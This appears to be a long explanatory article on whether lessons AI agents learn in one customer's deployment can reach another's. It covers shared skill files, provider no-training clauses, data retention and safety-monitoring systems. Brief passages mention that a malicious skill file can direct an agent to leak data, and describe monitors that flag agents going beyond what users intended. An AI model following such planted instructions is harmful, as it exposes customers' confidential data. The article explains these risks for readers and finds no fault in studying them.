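# Privacy, contractual and data-isolation limits on pooling what AI systems learn across customer deployments

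## How one AI deployment's experience could reach another

Pooling means using what AI systems learned while working for one organisation to improve the AI systems that work for another. Most organisations rent access to a large language model, a program that reads text and continues it, instead of training their own. They rent it from a provider, the company that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A bank, a hospital and a software firm may therefore all use the same model. Many of the same problems come up in each deployment, but for the most part they are solved separately each time.

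A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how it responds to any input. All copies of a released version normally share the same weights. An instance is one running copy, working on one task or conversation. A deployment is all the instances that one customer runs, together with that customer's data, tools and settings. Many instances now work as agents, which run programs, read files and operate other software over many steps, and discover information they weren't given.

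### Why a session leaves the model unchanged

Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, advises thinking of them as stateless functions. A model takes in text, produces a continuation, and is left unchanged. A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because the software around it resends the whole conversation with each new message. The text a model can take in at once is its context window, which is where whatever an instance learns while working is held.

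A model can learn a good deal during a session and then lose it. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, described co-writing an essay with a model. Its first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself, the next ones were good. By the end of the session, the model had lost that grasp of his style. Agents start over in the same way. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Using agent memory*, each session in its agent service begins with a fresh context and loses its state at the end unless the customer has set up a place to save notes.

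The missing ability is continual learning, which would let a model make lasting improvements from its work after release. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, report that models on the major platforms serve requests without ever updating their weights for individual users. One old obstacle is that new training tends to overwrite earlier skills. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues (2024), in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge*, describe how researchers have tried to overcome this so that models can keep learning during deployment instead of being frozen after training. Cost is another obstacle. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel estimates that the open model DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when more than 2,400 streams of text share the same weights. A single user with private weights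 might cost a hundred times as much to serve. These are rough estimates, but they explain why providers prefer to keep everyone on the same copy.

Exceptions exist in the laboratory. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its own graded answers on practice mathematics problems, and let it edit the weights directly, with no training run. Its best edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. It withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions, and smaller models of the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. These results are still some way from an agent that gets better at accounting by doing a bank's accounts.

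### The case for merging experience

Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto computer scientist who helped found the field of neural networks, gave a well-known reason to think that many copies could learn as one. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, starts from the separation of software and hardware. Any digital machine can run exactly the same model. A brain, or an analog computer that works like one, stores what it knows in the quirks of its own material, so the knowledge dies with the hardware. A successor can acquire it only by imitating the older system's outputs, which is slow. Identical digital copies have a shortcut. Each one studies different data and works out how its weights ought to change, and then all of them adopt the average of those changes. If *w* is the common set of weights and copy *i* proposes the change Δᵢ, each of the *n* copies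 ends up with

w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

and so carries a trace of data it never saw. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, available in part as CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he put the exchange at around a trillion bits for a model with a trillion connections.

Hinton credits this mechanism for the breadth of what GPT-4 and Gemini know. But that knowledge came from training, where one company holds the data and runs all the copies. The argument needs another step before it applies to released models working for customers.

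Patel's 2025 essay argues that people are useful mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, which today's models can't do. He compares teaching a model through written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing notes to the next. He thinks no set of notes would let the last student play well on the first try. If models could learn on the job, however, copies would be learning every occupation at once, and unlike human workers they could merge what they learned. Patel thinks wide deployment and merging might then be enough to cause an "intelligence explosion" with no further progress in algorithms, whereas the term usually means a runaway in which AI systems design ever better successors. His argument depends on models learning on the job, and in 2025 he gave even odds that they would do this as well as people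 by 2032.

Patel's later essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could bring lessons from their work back to a "hive mind" model, which would absorb them in batches. Patel expects diminishing returns. The first thousand consulting agents would each learn a great deal, but the millionth might see nothing that the others had missed. If he is right, pooling matters most for rare lessons, since a large customer will run into the common ones on its own.

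Much of what an agent learns in one deployment is also useless in another. Patel's own example is a biologist who must recognise cells in slides as one particular laboratory prepares them. Dennis and colleagues provide a rough count, based on 1,146 test questions drawn from ten simulated software projects. Of these, 808 concerned facts about the particular project and 184 concerned the user's preferences. Only 154, about 13 per cent, concerned lessons from mistakes, the category most likely to help another customer. A model wrote the conversations in the simulated projects, so the share in real work could be quite different.

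Both arguments depend on experience being allowed to leave the place where it arose. Averaging requires each copy to send out its weight changes, and Patel's merged worker requires employers to let someone else's model carry away what it learned on their premises. Many have not agreed to that. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* promises business customers that the company will not train on their inputs or outputs unless they opt in. In his 2026 predictions, Patel suggests that providers may seek consent by subsidising customers who allow training on their sessions and withholding the very best models from those who refuse. *FedSkillGit* (2026), a proposal for improving agents' instructions across separate data owners, notes that most existing methods assume that experience has a single owner or that one party can access it centrally.

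### A fault that two banks share

Suppose an agent at bank A is reconciling a month of payments in a widely used accounting package, and the totals don't match. After several hours, the agent discovers that the package drops the last row of any export longer than 10,000 rows and still reports success. The agent exports the month week by week instead, and the totals match. A week later, an agent at bank B, running on the same model and using the same package, runs into the same fault and has to diagnose it from scratch.

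The workaround fits in two sentences and mentions no customer of bank A. But the agent found it in a session full of names, account numbers and balances, and bank B is a competitor of bank A.

### From one session to many

For bank B to benefit, someone has to record the lesson, keep it, separate it from the rest of the session, merge it with lessons from other sessions, and distribute the result. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Alibaba that does all five for a group of users.

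SkillClaw logs the user's request, each of the agent's actions, every error and tool result, and the final response. Ma and colleagues want the whole sequence because most failures are procedural, such as a wrong argument format or a missing check, and don't show in the final answer. Bank A's finished reconciliation would look like any other, and the discovery would be somewhere in the middle of the log.

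The log then has to be kept until someone examines it. SkillClaw processes each day's sessions the following night, so it needs logs to be kept for only a day. Anthropic's agent service keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them, while other arrangements discard the text almost immediately.

Extraction separates the general lesson from the particulars of the case. Anthropic sells a version of this called "dreaming", a scheduled process that reads past sessions and saved notes to find recurring mistakes and successful routines. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) cites Harvey, a company that makes AI for legal work, whose agents used dreaming to remember workarounds for file types and tools. Completion rates rose about sixfold in Harvey's tests, though the announcement does not describe the tests. These lessons are the same kind as in the two-bank example, but they are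 shared only among one customer's own agents.

To merge lessons from different users, SkillClaw gathers all the sessions that used the same set of instructions and compares the ones that succeeded with the ones that failed, because one user's fix may work only in that user's setup. A lesson can also be wrong. Dennis and colleagues give an example in which a model extracted from a coding session the false lesson that Python's standard library has no function called hmac.new(). Without checks, a shared pool would spread that error to every user. SkillClaw therefore tests the old and new instructions against each other overnight and keeps the new version only if it does better. Every user's agent receives the accepted version the next morning.

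Ma and colleagues tried this with eight simulated users over six days. Scores rose in all four task categories they report, for example from 54.0 to 60.3 per cent in social interaction and from 11.6 to 21.8 per cent in creative work. Some of the improvement looks like noise. The entire rise in the safety category, from 24 to 32 per cent, appeared after a night when the system kept its existing instructions and added none. The baseline is also the first day, rather than eight users who each learn alone, so the figures can't show how much of the gain came from pooling. A smaller test gives better evidence of which kinds of lesson transfer well. After one round of revision, success at saving a report in the required way rose from 28.3 to 100 per cent, while success at interpreting deadlines rose only from 41.1 to 48.0. The first task had failed because the system lacked a procedure that someone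 could write down, and Bank A's workaround is a procedure of that kind.

### Records, notes and weights

A lesson from one deployment can reach another in three forms. The most complete is the session record, which contains the stored prompts, outputs, tool calls and corrections from an instance's work. It keeps details that nobody has yet recognized as important, along with all of the customer's confidential material from that work.

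Written notes are much smaller. A memory store is a collection of notes that an agent saves and reads again in later sessions. In Anthropic's service, the notes are text files that many sessions can share, and they belong to one workspace, a section of a single customer's account. They spread easily within a deployment but leave it only if the customer exports them. A skill file is a set of written instructions for a kind of task that any agent can load. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes the format as a folder containing a main document and, where useful, scripts. The agent sees only a name and a short description until a task requires the rest. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025, and the Agent Skills website reports that a large number of AI tools support it, so a skill file can move from one provider's products to another's.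 Bank A's staff could read such a file before releasing it, but Bank B's staff would have to read it too, since a malicious skill can direct an agent to leak data.

The third way to carry experience between deployments is a weight update, which changes the model's own parameters. Dennis and colleagues tested nightly updates on a small open model. Another model extracted facts from the day's conversations and wrote about twenty practice exchanges for each fact, and the researchers then trained a small set of additional weights on those exchanges. Without notes, the updated model scored 80.4 per cent on questions about the original conversation. A model relying on a summary scored 36.8 per cent after three rounds of compression and new work, while one with the full conversation in view scored 90.1 per cent. The result favours weight updates over repeated summaries, but the main comparison omits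 a fairer alternative, a plain file of the extracted facts, which would probably be enough for a two-sentence workaround.

Patel's saxophone example illustrates that some skills may be impossible to write down in a file. Sharing model weights may be the only way to transfer those skills between deployments. The drawback for a cautious customer is that nobody can read through a weight update to see what information it reveals.

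### Two kinds of barrier

A barrier is institutional when the transfer is possible but someone forbids it or does not want it, as when bank A's contract bars the provider from using its sessions for training. A barrier is technical when the transfer would fail even with everyone's permission. For example, bank A might agree, but a workaround learned there could lose its effect when the provider averages the bank's weight update with a thousand others. Patel concedes in his 2026 predictions that pooling many customers' altered weights may be harder than updating one customer's, though he expects researchers to solve the problem.

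Once bank A has deleted its session records, no technology can extract a lesson from them, but the barrier is still institutional because a different retention decision would have kept the lesson available. Privacy cleaning can create institutional and technical barriers at once. A rule may require the provider to strip numbers from a record before using it, and software that cannot distinguish a row count from an account number may then remove the one figure, 10,000, needed to understand the workaround.

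What blocks sharing also depends on how the lesson is stored. An agent at bank A could already write the workaround into a skill file, and an agent at bank B could load it, so any barrier to sharing it is institutional. If a skill can only be stored in model weights, permission to share it might change very little until merging weights works.

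## Contract terms that forbid training on customer data

The provider needs permission to use the session in which the agent found bank A's workaround before it can pass the workaround on to bank B. By default it doesn't have that permission. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all promise business customers not to train models on a customer's material unless that customer agrees. These promises don't all rule out the same uses, though they sound alike.

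### The promises of four providers

OpenAI's services agreement lets the company use Customer Content, meaning what the customer and its end users put in and what the service produces from it, for only four purposes: providing the service, complying with the law, enforcing its policies and preventing abuse. It also bars OpenAI from using the content to "develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. This wording comes from the May 2025 version. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, a newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, and the passages it quotes show that both restrictions are worded the same.

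Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* define customer content as submissions and the responses to them, and say that Anthropic may not "train models" on that content. In *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google Cloud promises that Google won't train or fine-tune any AI model on a customer's data without prior permission or instruction. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples.) Google also keeps temporary copies of inputs to speed up later requests, but it never uses one project's copies to serve another project.

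Microsoft's promise may be narrower. According to Redress Compliance, a consultancy that advises on software contracts, Microsoft does not by default train "foundation models", the large general models underneath its products, on Customer Data. If the contract uses the term "foundation models", the promise might not cover a small special-purpose model. Prompts and completions count as Customer Data under current terms, but the consultancy warns that the clause has changed between versions and advises customers to get written confirmation tied to the current one. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* that from April 2026 it would train on individual users' coding sessions unless they opted out, and it exempted business accounts.

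A customer can lift these bans. OpenAI's business customers can do so through a setting in its API dashboard, according to *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can turn on "Development Partner Mode", which lets Anthropic use submitted data in connection with its products and services, including for training. This permission is much broader than the ban it lifts. Customers can also have a model fine-tuned for their own use without sharing their data with anyone else. OpenAI (2026) promises that such custom models belong to the customer alone and that it does not share them. Such fine-tuning could permanently teach bank A's agents the workaround, but it would not help bank B.

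Providers can mostly change these promises. Anthropic may change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, but not retroactively, so a looser clause shouldn't allow training on content that customers submitted under the old one. Under its May 2025 terms, OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes it considers material and treats continued use as acceptance. Order forms that both sides signed before the notice generally keep the old terms, so customers with signed order forms are better protected than those who accepted the terms online.

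OpenAI has already reworded its ban once. The earlier version (OpenAI, 2023) had no exception for customers who consent and didn't list preventing abuse as a permitted purpose. Supplementary documents can also change the terms. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, override the main agreement where the two conflict. Microsoft lists its revisions in its *Summary of Changes* (2026), which has entries as recent as November 15. But SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, found that Microsoft had removed a protection against copyright claims in June 2026 without mentioning it in the change notes. The protection was unrelated to training, but a customer who relied on the notes would have missed its removal.

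Large buyers with enough bargaining power can evidently get stricter terms from OpenAI. In the agreement that the US government's purchasing agency approved in April 2026, OpenAI also promises not to use customer content to "train any models" or "for commercial advantage", except for work done solely for that customer. Both parties must sign any material changes.

### Five uses that the wording may or may not cover

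In *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition*, Stanford law students Dinneen and Vagle (2026) argue that the standard promises are too vague to protect businesses. Their larger worry is that providers will use what they learn from customers to compete with those customers, though they write that it is unclear whether, or how far, AI companies currently do this. They base their case on incentives and on gaps in the contracts, which readers can check against the text.

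The table shows how the two main wordings of the ban apply to five things a provider might want to do with bank A's session. It leaves out the effect of any other clause in the contract.

| Use of the session | "Train models" (Anthropic) | "Develop or improve the Services" (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the weights of a released model | Barred | Barred |
| Building an evaluation set | Not covered | Barred if the tests guide work on a product; unclear for internal research |
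| Tuning a system prompt | Not covered | Barred on a plain reading |
| Training a safety classifier | Barred on a plain reading | Unclear |
| Keeping de-identified summaries | Not covered | Unclear until someone uses them |

An evaluation set is a collection of test tasks for measuring a model. Bank A's reconciliation would make a good test task, since the package reports success even though it has lost a row. Testing a model on the task doesn't change its weights, so it isn't training. It could still help the provider a great deal, because engineers would see the failure and write their own training examples to fix it. Dinneen and Vagle ask whether work that customers never see counts as part of OpenAI's "Services" at all. OpenAI defines the word as its business offerings together with associated software and tools, so it is arguable whether the definition covers a model that only its researchers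 use.

A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. If the provider added a line about exports longer than 10,000 rows, every customer's agent would benefit at once and no weights would change. Dinneen and Vagle list this as a doubtful case under both contracts. The doubt seems small for OpenAI, because improving the system prompt of a product it sells improves the service. Anthropic's ban on training does leave a gap here.

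A safety classifier is a small model that sorts text into categories, such as harmless and suspicious, so training one on customer content is training a model. Anthropic's shorter ban therefore seems to forbid it, as does Google's, which applies to any AI model. OpenAI's two sentences conflict here, since a better classifier improves the service but also prevents abuse, which is one of the four permitted purposes.

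De-identified summaries raise a different problem, because they may not be customer content at all. Anthropic's definition covers submissions and "responses". Dinneen and Vagle point out that a summary the provider's software writes for the provider's own use, and never shows the customer, is arguably neither. They also note that Anthropic has published methods for condensing conversations into categories of use, at least for safety monitoring. OpenAI does something similar on a modest scale. According to its enterprise privacy page, as quoted by ConductAtlas, OpenAI may run automated classifiers over business data, partly to understand how people use its services, and it regards the resulting labels as metadata that contain none of the business data. Bank B would have no use for a label such as "accounting, reconciliation", but "export drops last row above 10,000" would give it everything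 it needs. Neither company's definition of customer content draws a line between these two kinds of label.

Other clauses close much of this gap. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat customer content as the customer's confidential information, which they may use only to exercise their rights and perform their obligations under the contract. Building an evaluation set for the next model is hard to describe as either. The provider also has to use the original session to write a summary of it, whatever the summary's own status. Dinneen and Vagle do not mention these confidentiality clauses when they discuss the contracts. They recommend that contracts list the permitted uses and forbid everything else, and OpenAI's agreement already has such a list in the sentence just before the one they quote.

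The contracts are therefore stricter than Dinneen and Vagle suggest, but a provider could still argue that testing its models on real work is part of its obligation to deliver a reliable service. Both companies send most disputes to arbitration, so an arbitrator would probably have to settle the point, and the decision would bind only the parties to that case.

The companies' public statements don't settle the question either, because OpenAI alone uses several wordings. Its contract forbids using customer data to develop or improve "the Services", while its page for business customers promises not to use their data for "training or improving our models". OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions only training. Using customer data to revise a system prompt would break the contractual promise but arguably neither of the public ones. Most likely, different people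 wrote the three texts and meant roughly the same thing. Even so, a customer with a complaint would need to rely on the contract.

### When another company resells the model

Many organisations never sign a contract with the company that trained their model. ServiceNow, which sells software to large businesses, agreed to a three-year deal to build OpenAI's models into its platforms, according to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026). If bank A's agent had come inside accounting software from a vendor with a similar deal, the session would be subject to the bank's promises to its account holders, the vendor's terms with the bank and OpenAI's terms with the vendor. OpenAI could learn from the session only if all three allowed it.

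In this arrangement the vendor is OpenAI's customer and the bank's staff are the vendor's end users. Their inputs still count as Customer Content, so OpenAI's ban on training covers them. But only the vendor can enforce the ban, because the agreement expressly gives no rights to third parties. If OpenAI broke its promise, the bank would have to pursue the vendor and hope that the vendor pursued OpenAI. The vendor also decides whether to opt in to training. It has to guarantee that it holds every permission needed for the material it sends, and cover OpenAI's costs if someone else sues over that material. A vendor that switched on sharing against its clients' wishes would take a serious legal risk for little obvious reward.

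The vendor may itself want to learn from its clients' data. IPsoft (2024), a business-software company, reserves the right to train its AI features on clients' inputs and outputs after de-identifying and aggregating them. A vendor with such terms could use bank A's sessions to improve its product for bank B, even if the provider of the underlying model learned nothing from them.

The provider's terms restrict how the vendor does this. OpenAI forbids customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, but lets them use those outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its fine-tuning service. Anthropic bars customers from using its services to train competing models or build competing products. A skill file is not a model, and a few lines about an accounting package hardly compete with Anthropic or OpenAI. So if its contract with bank A allowed it, the vendor could add the workaround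 to the instructions it gives every client's agent. This kind of pooling would reach only the vendor's own clients.

Cloud companies that sell access to AI models add their own terms and technical limits. When a customer runs Anthropic's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic has no technical access to the inputs and outputs, except for safety reviews of certain models. Outside that exception, Anthropic could not train on the sessions even if the contract allowed it. Google Cloud's reseller terms treat the reseller's data as the protected Customer Data and have a separate section for the reseller's clients. Microsoft applies different privacy and security terms to products that aren't its own. A bank that uses several models through several sellers has to work out which company has promised what about each model.

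### Detecting and punishing a breach

If the provider's next model handles long exports correctly from the start, bank A might suspect that the provider trained on its session. But the model could have learned about the fault from a public forum, the package's release notes or another customer that had opted in. Dinneen and Vagle consider it nearly impossible for customers to identify breaches reliably, because only the AI companies know what went into training. Without a whistleblower or a legal duty of disclosure, the customer has to guess. The confidentiality clauses also exclude anything the provider developed independently or found in public, so bank A couldn't prove its case from the model's behaviour alone.

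Audits give customers limited help in checking whether a provider trains on their data. OpenAI will send a customer its latest independent audit report once a year, but the report covers security policies and controls, and a company can protect its records from intruders and still train on them. OpenAI's data processing addendum (2025) also lets customers conduct their own audits where data protection law requires it, at their own expense and at most once a year. OpenAI may offer a summary of existing reports instead if the law permits, and the audit results are OpenAI's confidential information. The addendum applies only to personal data, so this right of audit wouldn't extend to a lesson like Bank A's workaround, which mentions no person.

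If bank A proved a breach, the contract would limit what it could recover. Anthropic caps damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months and excludes lost profits, so a bank that had paid $300,000 could recover no more than that, however valuable the information was. OpenAI sets a similar cap but lifts it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, which would probably include deliberate training on barred content. Customers of either company can also seek an order to stop further use. Such an order comes late if the model has already learned from the data, because removing information from a model is far harder than deleting it from a database, as Dinneen and Vagle note.

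They argue that no contract will deter a provider that expects to gain more from a breach than it would lose. In symbols, let G be the gain, p the probability that someone discovers the breach, D the damages and R the value of the business that the provider would lose. A provider that cared only about money would keep its promise when

p × (D + R) > G

For most customers p is small and the contract caps D, which leaves R as the main deterrent. R could be very large, because a provider caught training on one bank's records would alarm every other bank. In November 2024, users noticed a setting from 2019 that connected Office features to the internet, and claims spread that Microsoft was training language models on their documents (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Denies Training AI on Customer Data Following Uproar*, 2024). Microsoft publicly rejected the claims within days. The episode suggests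 that providers take such suspicions seriously, but also that reputation is an imprecise check, since the uproar grew out of a settings menu and outsiders could not directly test the denial.

R also depends on customers being able to leave. Dinneen and Vagle expect it to shrink if one or two providers get far ahead of the rest. They add that such a provider wouldn't need to cheat, because it could require permission to train as a condition of access. They propose outside audits of training data, damages fixed by statute, and legal protection for companies that share their negotiated data terms with one another. Audits would help most with p, the weakest part of the present arrangements.

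### What the clauses block between the two banks

Bank A's session record is customer content, so unless bank A opts in, the provider may neither train on it nor show it to bank B. Computing a weight update from the session is training, so the ban applies even if the provider averages that update with a thousand others before adding it to the shared model.

Notes in the agent's memory store probably have the same protection. They are output under OpenAI's definition, which covers whatever the service produces from the input. A note that an agent writes for its own later use is less clearly a "response" under Anthropic's definition, but it arguably becomes an input once a later session reads it.

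Whether contract terms prevent a skill file from being shared depends on who writes and sends it. Bank A owns its agent's outputs, and a no-training clause doesn't stop it from giving bank B a file that describes the workaround. Only its obligations to others or its reluctance to help a competitor would stop it. If OpenAI extracted the same file from bank A's session and sent it to every customer, it would break its promise not to use customer content to improve its services. If Anthropic did the same, it would not be training a model, so bank A would have to rely on the confidentiality clause.

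The contracts' training bans don't mention automated summaries that record only the fault and its fix, with nothing about the bank, and the definitions of customer content may not cover them. A cautious lawyer at the provider would still object that producing such a summary requires using a confidential session.

Bank A could avoid the question by reporting the lesson to the provider itself. Anthropic and OpenAI may freely use feedback that customers choose to send about their services, and Google has the same right in its terms for government buyers. An employee could explain in two sentences that the agent lost several hours because it didn't know about the 10,000-row limit. Anthropic's opt-in would release more, because it applies to the data that the customer submits and has no setting for releasing a single lesson.

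## Retention limits and zero data retention

A no-training clause forbids one use of session records, and the customer can lift it later, but no later agreement can restore records the provider has deleted. If bank A opted in to training today, the provider could train on its future sessions, but it could use last month's only if it still had a copy. The strictest retention limit is zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep prompts and outputs after processing, apart from stated exceptions.

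Storage and permission can combine in four ways.

| | Training allowed | Training barred |
|---|---|---|
| Record kept | The provider can study the session and train on it | The provider holds the lesson but may not train on it |
| Record deleted | The provider has permission but nothing to study | The provider has neither the record nor permission |

If individual users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let the company train on their sessions, it keeps those sessions for five years. If they refuse, it keeps them for 30 days, which is also its standard period for businesses.

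Most business use therefore leaves a record that the provider is not allowed to train on. A month is long enough to extract bank A's workaround, since Alibaba's SkillClaw needed logs for only a day. Some records last much longer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, transcripts of Claude Code sessions on staff members' own machines, which an organisation can retrieve through a compliance interface, are kept for six years unless the organisation has set another period. In all these cases, only the contract prevents the provider from using what it could learn from the records.

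If a ZDR customer also bars training, lifting only one of the two restrictions would not make its data available for training. OpenAI's promise to its ZDR customers allows for them to opt in to training, but at present OpenAI would have no retained data to train on.

### One request, with and without storage

Suppose bank A's agent sends the model a week of payments and asks why the totals differ. Under any contract, the provider's servers have to hold that text in memory while the model reads it and writes a reply. Retention arrangements differ in what happens to the text afterward.

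OpenAI normally stores two kinds of data. Its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, replies and safety classifier results, and it keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or a risk of harm requires. It also stores "application state", the data a feature needs to keep working. By default, it keeps replies sent through its Responses interface for at least 30 days. It keeps saved conversations and uploaded files until the customer deletes them.

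Anthropic's documentation gives two accounts of its default data retention. The page on its API (the interface through which customers' software calls the model) describes conversation content as not retained unless a feature or a particular model requires it. The Claude Code documentation lists 30 days as standard for all commercial customers, including those who use the API. A bank that needs to know which applies can check the retention period shown in its account settings.

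Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic does not keep prompts or responses in lasting storage ("at rest") after it returns the response. Anthropic and OpenAI grant ZDR only to customers they approve. Even under ZDR, when a customer repeatedly sends the same long prompt, the system can temporarily save, or cache, the intermediate numbers the model computed from it so that it can respond faster next time. Anthropic holds these numbers in memory and deletes them soon after the cache expires. OpenAI may keep an encrypted version on the machine that ran the model for up to 24 hours.

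Other exceptions last longer. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if the classifiers flag it. The sessions most likely to be kept from a ZDR customer are therefore those that looked like misuse, and an ordinary reconciliation would be kept only if it were flagged by mistake. Legal duties also override ZDR. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected image for manual review, whatever the customer's settings.

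OpenAI may also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models after written notice. It may then keep the content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

The exception most relevant to learning covers features that can't work without storage. At Anthropic these include batch jobs, uploaded files, hosted skill files and its entire agent service. At OpenAI they include its agents, fine-tuning and evaluation tools. Anthropic's API lets ZDR customers use these features, but ZDR doesn't cover the data involved. When companies use Claude Code under ZDR, however, Anthropic disables features that would store prompts or responses, according to its document *Zero data retention*.

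So ZDR makes it harder for bank A's own agents to learn from one another, even if nothing is shared with bank B. "Dreaming", the scheduled review of past sessions that Harvey used, runs inside Anthropic's agent service, so a bank that insists on ZDR for everything can't use it. The bank can still use Anthropic's memory tool, because it saves notes in the customer's own storage.

ZDR binds only the provider. Bank A may keep every transcript for as long as its own rules allow, and Claude Code already saves a plain-text copy on the user's machine. So the record of the 10,000-row fault may well survive, but the bank would hold it, not the provider.

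### The dispute over Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5. Anthropic classes both as Covered Models, which its *Covered Models* describes as a substantial step up in capability that creates elevated risk if misused. Anyone using them had to accept retention of prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* noted that this rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements.

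The data was retained for safety monitoring, and the ban on training stayed in place. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee could read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in cases such as an automated flag, and each access was recorded in a log the reviewers could not alter. A customer could turn on retention in one workspace and keep zero data retention in the others.

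Anthropic and Amazon gave different accounts of where the retained copies would go when customers used the models through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic told customers that the data would stay with Amazon. According to AWS's *Data retention* documentation, Amazon would share prompts and completions with Anthropic for up to 30 days, and customers had to turn on the "provider_data_share" setting before they could use Fable 5. Under AWS's account, two outside companies would hold a bank's records instead of one.

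Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its policy would be "unpopular with customers" and could damage its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

OpenAI didn't follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns of misuse across related interactions while keeping zero data retention (ZDR). Its existing checks under ZDR had judged each interaction separately. The new system keeps content on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that would use OpenAI's own storage, with encryption keys held by the customer. It promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

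The next day Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let enterprises keep the required logs in their own cloud accounts. Popular AI (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish*, relayed the report and objected that this would not be ZDR, since a mandatory copy would still exist. That objection is fair for customers that want no copy anywhere, but for pooling, the location of the copy matters more, because a provider can't study logs it doesn't hold.

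Anthropic announced the plan on September 1 as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 customers with helping to design it, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers would get ZDR on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Real-time checks on single requests continued, but for those customers Anthropic was accepting, for a few months, the blind spot it had given as its reason for the June policy.

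EFS entered public beta in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that EFS works with Anthropic's platform and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, with support for Microsoft's to follow.

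As of early December 2026, both systems have moved beyond the announcement stage. EFS is in beta for eligible organisations. OpenAI lists ZDR with Private Safety Processing among its data controls and provides a setup guide. Its documentation refers customers to an appendix of the promised technical white paper, so the paper evidently exists.

The June rule also remains the default. Anthropic applied it to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and a business without a special arrangement still has to accept 30 days of retention. The temporary ZDR option, which Anthropic can withdraw, now extends to Fable 5.2, but only for eligible customers' internal business applications and the clients of certain products built on Claude.

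### What leaves the customer's storage

If a bank chooses customer-held storage under EFS, its prompts and responses go to its own cloud account, where it sets the encryption keys and access rules. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Automated monitoring then scans a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, and agents that go beyond what their users intended. When it detects a worrying pattern, it produces a "Safety Case" containing no prompts or responses for the bank's security team. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and on the version that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring itself.

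OpenAI's system has a similar division. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more, for example to appeal an account restriction.

If bank A's reconciliation passed through either system, the monitor would read the whole session, find nothing suspicious and raise no alert. Information about the 10,000-row fault would stay in the bank's storage. Even if a long series of weekly exports looked like data theft and triggered an alert, OpenAI would learn at most something like "possible data theft, medium severity", which would not be enough to help bank B's agent.

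Customer-held storage does change who could pass on the lesson. Under the June policy, Anthropic's servers held a month of sessions, and bank A's consent would have been enough to release them for training. Under EFS, bank A would have to consent and also hand over the data. But the bank now has a searchable record that its own staff can study and could use to write a skill file. A bank that had asked for ZDR and kept no logs of its own would have had nothing to search. The lesson is therefore more likely to be preserved, but the bank that holds it has little reason to help a competitor.

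The monitoring also shows that software designed by a provider can read many sessions inside a customer's storage and produce a short finding without exposing the text to the provider's staff. Instead of cyberattacks, similar software could look for faults in accounting packages. But Anthropic promises not to train models or classifiers on the stored data, and its customers agreed to a search for misuse, so a search for lessons would need new permission.

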